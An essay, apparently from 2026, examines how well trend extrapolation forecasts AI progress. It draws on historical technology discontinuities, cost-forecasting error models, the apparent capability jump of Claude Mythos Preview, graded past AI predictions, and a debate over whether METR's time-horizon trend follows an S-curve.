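AI Impacts researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for steep graphs. For each suggestion they investigated, they looked for a measure with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, they used the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and never got round to others. AI Impacts warns that the collection is probably heavily skewed towards jumps, because the researchers were looking for them.

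*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends and lists ten events that each put at least one trend more than a century ahead of a clear earlier pattern. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained such a jump. Five more events caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the fitted line by at least ten years, but the records were too sparse or noisy for this to mean much.

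Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, show how the researchers measured a jump in years of progress at the old rate. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 kelvin in 1986. A ceramic discovered in 1987 worked at 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin gain would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the jump was 140 years. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before, so the trend also broke. The 1986 record, set by a related ceramic, was only 26 years ahead of the trend.

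For nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on the measure. In power per kilogram, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings, which would have taken more than five thousand years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about seven thousand years. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, typically by a factor of a hundred thousand, with nothing in between, according to *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015).

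The jump disappears when measured by cost. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden drop in cost.

Jumps can also come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, which ships had set until then. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner a few years later. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed appeared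 in the transatlantic record all at once. Grace points out that some such jumps are predictable. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen a leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons.

### What the survey implies for AI

Grace reports that the average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year. At that rate, AI would have about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in the next decade. This figure is too high because of how the trends were selected, and AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

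However, the figure gives equal weight to every year, including long periods with almost no progress. For example, the tallest human structure took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13. Large jumps made up 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. If their frequency depends on the amount of progress rather than the passage of time, a field that moves as fast as AI should have more of them per year. The base rate could therefore be too high or too low.

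The number of jumps also varied with what the trend measured. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. A broad index of AI ability is probably more like those six than like the size of ships, which is some reason to expect it to be smooth.

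The two AI trends in the survey were also smooth. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest drew researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on just two years of contest results. Computer chess departed most noticeably from its trend in 2008, by four years.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress were common, occurring at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the printing press arrived, for example, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and extrapolating from the new level at the old rate will give too low a forecast.

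### Is human-level AI a special case?

A low base rate of jumps in technology would matter less if there were a particular reason to expect one in AI. AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people have proposed for expecting a jump near human-level AI and found none of them convincing.

One argument that AI progress could jump comes from human evolution. Humans and other apes are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. A small step in evolution seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability, so a small step in AI research might do the same. AI Impacts replies that rather than the ability to build spacecraft, evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. A developer who aimed directly at human abilities might have got much of the way there with a chimpanzee-sized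 brain. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets people share inventions, than to individual intelligence.

The reply shows that the evolutionary record doesn't require a jump in AI. But the reply depends on developers working on the right abilities from the start, and GPT-3 surprised people with abilities that nobody had been aiming for.

Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things, and few of those discoveries caused jumps. A related worry is that the owner of a human-level AI could copy it onto huge numbers of computers. Copying can magnify a jump but can't cause one, because all software can be copied, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already on the same machines.

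Thresholds in value are harder to dismiss, because a slight improvement can matter enormously if it makes an AI just good enough to replace a person. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so the speed of bullets jumps but value for money does not. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since their power leapt while their cost per ton was unremarkable. This reasoning requires people to see the threshold coming. Grace notes that by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale.

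Several of these replies depend on jumps being rare. When AI Impacts wrote the review, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full survey, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Her conclusion weakens the replies somewhat, but it doesn't strengthen the arguments they answer. The review also considers AI that improves itself, but as a gradual acceleration that might come to resemble a jump.

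### How well past costs predict later ones

A forecaster needs to know the size of ordinary errors as well as the chance of a dramatic one. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They chose these technologies mainly because data existed, so the sample is not skewed towards jumps. From every possible starting year, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast each technology's costs up to twenty years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

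Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is a random surprise with standard deviation σ. In a random walk the surprise is permanent and the next forecast starts from the current cost, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit costs are expected to return to the line.

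To forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes, we take the latest value and add τ times the average past change. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. There will be τ new shocks, and if they are independent, their combined variance is σ²τ. The estimated drift is also uncertain, because it is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of σ²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/m. Adding the two gives:

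error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data, the variance is 1.2σ² one year ahead and 10σ² five years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.9 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead. The table gives typical errors as multiples of σ.

| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 5 years of data | 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
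| 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

Only a longer record reduces the uncertainty about the drift. The average yearly change is the difference between the last value and the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. If AI progress is anything like a random walk, we can learn little more about the underlying pace from twenty model releases in two years than from three. The faster trend that began with reasoning models is a little over two years old, so the first column roughly applies to forecasts based on that trend alone.

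Farmer and Lafond applied the method to 33 years of solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, with a σ of 0.15. They concluded that prices would probably keep falling at about that rate, but gave a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Where the formula falls short

Errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlated shocks. An unexpectedly good year tends to be followed by another, so errors build up instead of cancelling. They got a good match by setting the parameter for this effect to 0.63. With that correction, their formula predicts a typical error at five years of about 3.7 times the error at one year, instead of 2.9 times.

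They also found that costs were less predictable in technologies that improved faster. Across the sample, σ was roughly three quarters of the average yearly improvement, in logarithms. If the same ratio held for AI, a forecast from five years of data would typically be off by about ten months of progress after one year and nearly two and a half years of progress after five. The correction for linked shocks would raise the five-year figure to about three years. Measures of AI ability may well be steadier than technology costs, but the ratio gives a sense of how wrong a sensible extrapolation can be even if nothing unusual happens.

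*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on the total number of units produced so far, which might be more accurate because manufacturers learn by making things. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. They should agree while production grows exponentially and diverge if its growth rate changes.

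Most importantly, the formula omits changes in the process itself, since it assumes that μ and σ stay constant. If a technology's pace doubled just after someone made a forecast, then five years later the forecast would be off by five years of progress at the old pace, about twice the typical error above. A longer record would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the old pace.

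Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, but the breaks occurred in their data and contributed to the errors they observed. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring for a forecaster with many technologies to predict, because the average error across them already includes some breaks, but less so for someone who cares about one technology and has a particular reason to expect its pace to change.

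The results also look slightly better than they should because the technologies were selected in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, which a forecaster could not have known early on. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

### Claude Mythos and the jump of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that seemed to be well ahead of the company's own trend. The system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, has a section on this trend. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each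 part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The size of the speedup depended heavily on where Anthropic split the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos, so one analyst multiplied two months by 4.3 and got more than eight months of progress at the old pace.

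That is probably too high, because the steeper slope depends almost entirely on two models. Their scores, read off Anthropic's chart, were about 153 and 161, and an eight-point gain would have taken six months at the earlier pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also estimates that about six months of progress took two months, or three if the period is measured to a full release.

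Subtracting the two months that actually passed gives a jump of four to seven months. The table compares this with the historical cases.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | about 350 |
| New ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |
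| Best chess program, 2008 | Playing strength | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's capability index | 0.3 to 0.6 |

Mythos fell far short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

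The jump is better judged against the normal scatter around the trend. If Anthropic's index were as noisy, relative to its pace, as the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data, a two-month forecast would typically miss by nearly four months of progress. Mythos would then be between one and two standard deviations above the forecast, which is not remarkable. Earlier Claude models seem to have stayed closer to the trend than that, so the jump was probably more unusual than this comparison implies. The estimate of Mythos's ability was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it.

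### Fluke, bigger model or faster research?

The simplest of the explanations Todd considers are that Mythos was a lucky result or that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic's models had been behind on the public ECI, and outside estimates put Mythos roughly on the industry-wide trend. In that case, Anthropic's progress jumped while the frontier moved at its usual pace. However, these estimates are not independent evidence, because they only convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, as a commenter on Todd's essay points out.

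Tests of hacking ability provide evidence of a real jump in at least one area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit security weaknesses, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute, but finds some of the cyber results compatible with anything from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

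Another possibility is that Anthropic trained a much bigger model than usual. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company that increases its training compute ahead of schedule gets next year's improvement early, but it can't keep doing so. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was only about one point above the old trend line, as we would expect if Mythos's size explained the difference rather than a sudden improvement in Anthropic's methods. But Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos used about 10^27 operations, which is roughly what a leading model would have used by then if the industry's training compute had kept growing at its long-run rate.

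Todd also suggests that models may be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over from tasks of a few weeks to tasks of many months. If so, progress on long tasks would keep accelerating. One reader objected that people don't develop this way, because a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project that lasts for years.

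The most consequential explanation is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic denied that this caused the jump. In passages that *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes, the company attributes the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people responsible. It admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. Staff had also credited Mythos with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use, but closer examination did not support those claims.

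Todd's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Progress would have had to be about three times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Todd thinks 1.6 times is more realistic. Because research also needs compute, that gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Researchers also had to do most of the work on Mythos with earlier, weaker models.

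Todd found luck, catching up and a larger training run the most plausible explanations, but did not rule out the others. These explanations imply different forecasts. If the jump was luck, later models should return to the old trend. If it came from one unusually large training run, later models should improve at the old rate, perhaps from a higher starting level. The trend would become steeper only with a lasting change in how models learn or how fast researchers work. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace supports a steeper trend, but it doesn't show that whatever produced Mythos also caused the later acceleration.

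## How well have extrapolations of AI progress done so far?

Farmer and Lafond could check their method against thousands of past forecasts. The record for AI is much shorter, but enough predictions can now be checked to show a pattern. Most people who have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022 expected too little, and many would have been more accurate if they had extended the recent trend.

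### Eighteen months of predictions

The widest recent comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers 18 months of predictions by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these executives expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

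Many of the predictions come from a panel that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so some of the scores are for his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
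| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts were still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours looked on track in October. In March 2025 he had also made projections for the end of 2026 based on a "continuation of trend". By his count, about three of those projections were on track and three or four were too slow.

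The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

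Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, when only the ones that were too low could be shown to be wrong. If someone predicts 32 percent by December and the score reaches 94 percent in September, the forecast is already too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of December. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading laboratories by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. Some of the misses are so large that it is still hard to doubt that the forecasts tended to be too low, but a count of misses in October will exaggerate how one-sided they are.

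### Why a trend line can win and still be too low

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares human judgement with simple trend extrapolation, using a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend.

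On the four AI questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. These forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The tournament comparison covers all 38 questions, and the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the trend rule beats people by on AI in particular.

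Extrapolating progress requires choosing which trend to extend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50 percent time horizon for the end of the year. The record was about five hours, set by a model released in late November. At the long-run pace, the horizon would reach just under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 80th percentile was 40. Two weeks later, METR published revised doubling times. Starting from the same five hours, the 131-day doubling time since 2023 gives about 42 hours by the end of 2026, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 115. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra's guess for December was more than 100 hours.

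Todd made a similar choice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fade, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two outcomes. This is a reasonable way to limit the size of the error when both outcomes seem likely, but it guarantees some error whichever one occurs.

He also blames the scale he had in mind. On a benchmark where progress is steady in logarithms, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but he had been thinking of it as more like going from 10 to 12. FrontierMath shows how much the scale matters. Its best score in late 2024 was 2 percent before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24 percent after. A year later it was 40.7 percent. Under the formula behind the ECI, steady progress in ability adds a fixed amount each year to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. That amount is 0.78 if measured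 from 24 percent, and a second year of it gives a score of 60 percent at the end of 2026. It is 3.5 if measured from 2 percent, and a second year gives 96 percent. The 96 percent is close to what happened, but nobody could have known in advance to start the line just before o3 rather than just after it.

Other forecasters did better on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, almost exactly right. They were also close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1 against an actual 1.13), and somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues (88 percent against an actual 81). The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected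 machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress, but those with longer timelines did about as well.

Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, where they expected a top score of 62 percent and the best model scored 82. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen of them gave and suspects that one cause was a failure to extrapolate, since people argued that the test sounded hard instead of looking at how fast scores were rising. They were further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly rate of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many of them did extrapolate here, assuming that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but the survey had given them an outdated starting figure and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

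A broad index has been easier to extrapolate. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December, a score of 155.1. A line through those two points reaches about 162 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, so nobody could have made exactly this forecast in December. Still, the index stayed close to its recent slope during months when forecasters made large errors on single benchmarks.

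### A slowdown that did not arrive

In February 2026, three researchers argued that the time-horizon trend was already bending the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that it had passed its inflection point, after which each year adds fewer hours than the last. The usual formula for such a curve is:

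h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the S-curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by that exponential gives 1 − h/K, so an S-curve at 1 percent of its ceiling is 1 percent below the exponential, and one at 10 percent is 10 percent below. The table compares an exponential that doubles every four months with an S-curve that has the same early growth and a ceiling of 64 hours.

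| Month | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 51 hours |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first 16 months. Even at month 24, when the S-curve reaches its inflection point, both values fall within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, and a fitted ceiling depends heavily on the last few points.

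The fitting method gave those points even more weight. METR measures errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself. Under their method, a one-hour error counts the same for a model with a five-hour horizon as for one with a two-minute horizon, so the newest models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make a fair comparison difficult, that they judged their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's line.

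Their second model, which offers a more interesting argument for a slowdown, splits ability into a base part and a reasoning part, gives each its own S-curve and multiplies the two. The paper's proof covers any number of equally steep parts that level off one after another. With three parts, all growing exponentially at first, the product's growth rate starts at three times that of any one part. It falls by a third of its initial value each time a part levels off, and growth stops after the last one. This plateau depends on the list of parts being complete, and growth can resume if researchers find another source of improvement. Ge and colleagues say that they modelled only the two factors they considered most important, and that multiplying them is a choice that needs much more testing.

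Two months later, Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves avoided the problem of judging curves on old data, but it was a poor test of this idea. None of the eight was an S-curve, and only those made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown.

New models soon provided a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so if the record of about five hours was already past that point, the ceiling would be below about ten hours. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) shows the next model landing far from the predicted curve. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was also above that ceiling, although its interval included horizons below it. The 80 percent horizon then reached three hours in April. METR had found 80 percent horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, so this corresponds to a 50 percent horizon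 of roughly 12 to 18 hours.

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but denies that it has to do so just when someone analyses it. He compares the paper with years of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and with repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. His example of a real ceiling is the airspeed record, which stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The speed gains from each generation of engine flattened in turn, and eventually nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. He suggests that an engineer and an economist might have predicted this by studying what was driving the trend.

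For anyone who has no such understanding of AI, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his version, a trend that is a years old has a chance of a/(a + s) of lasting another s years. Counting from 2019, the trend in AI was seven years old, so it had a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years. But the answer depends on what counts as the trend. The faster pace that came with reasoning models is only a little over two years old, so by the same rule it has a nearly even chance of ending within the next two. Lindy's Law therefore gives much better odds that progress will continue than that it will continue at the current rate.

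Ge and colleagues had said that they aimed to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. They have a good case on fragility, since METR's original seven-month trend also failed, by predicting slower progress than occurred. But their claim that the inflection point "has already passed" is a prediction about the next few models, and it is fair to judge it as one.

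Some predictions of decline had even less support. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the claims of Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22 percent in each of 2024 and 2025, and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron's claim was more about business than about AI's abilities. Luu had earlier found that well-known futurists' predictions were also generally wrong.

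### Forecasts that proved too fast

Forecasters have also expected jumps that did not come. Ryan Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than usual, and that the speedup might be a one-off gain from o3. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

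According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become good at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. This mostly didn't happen during 2025, and a senior employee of an AI company cited this as a reason to expect general AI later.

By March 2026, Greenblatt had changed his mind again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and raises the same probability to just under 30 percent. His largest error concerned software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but now thought it was about twenty times as long. He attributed this to AI's ability to write its own tests and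 keep correcting its work until it passes them.

The August forecast was not clearly bad. METR later revised its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours. Six months of doubling every 170 days would take that to about seven hours, which is below the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 but well inside the interval. A few months of releases led him to cut his estimate by two fifths, and a few more months of releases then led him to nearly double it.

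*AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many figures that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and its valuation was behind. Progress on time horizons was at 104 percent of the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 66 percent of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

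In the spring, the same group found that progress was faster than it had predicted. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were calling the extent to which AI was speeding up research "very unexpected".

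Famous people's predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as misses, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger collects the loudest claims by design, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

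It also seems to conflict with Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies. The scoring method explains part of the conflict. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, but Todd would count it as slightly early. His rule allows a six-month prediction to take up to 18 months, which is generous for anyone who has to plan around the date. One of the boldest predictions is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

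### Many questions, few independent tests

These studies contain dozens of scored questions but far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because most of the forecasts made in 2025 depended on whether the faster trend of the reasoning models would last. It did, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. If it had faded, they might all have been too high.

A standard formula shows how much such links reduce the evidence from a set of forecasts. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is only as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small, because the same few models set the records on most of the benchmarks.

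The forecasters also overlap. Cotra finished third in the survey of 421 people, and the surveys recruit from a small community whose members read one another's work. Many also grade their own forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra returned in August to ten tasks she had made predictions about in January, and two AI models helped her judge them. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, but logistics was only roughly on track. She had given an 80 percent chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and in August she couldn't tell whether it could. She also notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

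More forecasts should be tested with time, but some of the most useful may never be clearly tested. For example, Cotra's range for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, but METR has warned that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

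## Does a steady trend on a measure show what AI will be able to do?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still not know whether AI will be able to do a particular task, such as settling a famous conjecture or running a research project. To forecast an event from a trend, the forecaster has to estimate both how high the measure will be on a given date and how high it must be for the event to happen. Checking past forecasts of scores and time horizons mostly tests how well forecasters make the first estimate.

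### The height that matters

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* is a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The page accepts that extending a steady trend for another year or two often works, but nobody knows which value of the measure corresponds to which real-world outcome.

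The page's example is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a language model's loss. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. By the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.1. A forecaster could be confident of both figures and have no idea how well either model plays chess. The only way to find out is to train the models and play against them. If Anyone Builds It says that trend lines also don't show the level at which an AI could kill everyone, so it doesn't use them to predict dates.

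This objection is strongest for measures like loss, which don't correspond to any particular task. Time horizons are easier to interpret, and their exponential growth limits how much an unknown threshold affects the forecast. If the horizon is now h and doubles every D months, it will reach H after D × log₂(H/h) months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's latest update gives the best models a time horizon of about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table shows how long the trend would take to get from 40 hours to three possible thresholds for automating AI research.

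| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 32 months | 63 months |

The highest threshold is 120 times the lowest, but at the recent pace AI would reach them only about two years apart. Errors in the current horizon would change the dates even less. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human task times would move each date in the middle column by about four months.

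A worse possibility is that METR's tasks leave out something that research requires. No horizon on those tasks would then be long enough, and the trend line could pass all three thresholds without AI taking over any research.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

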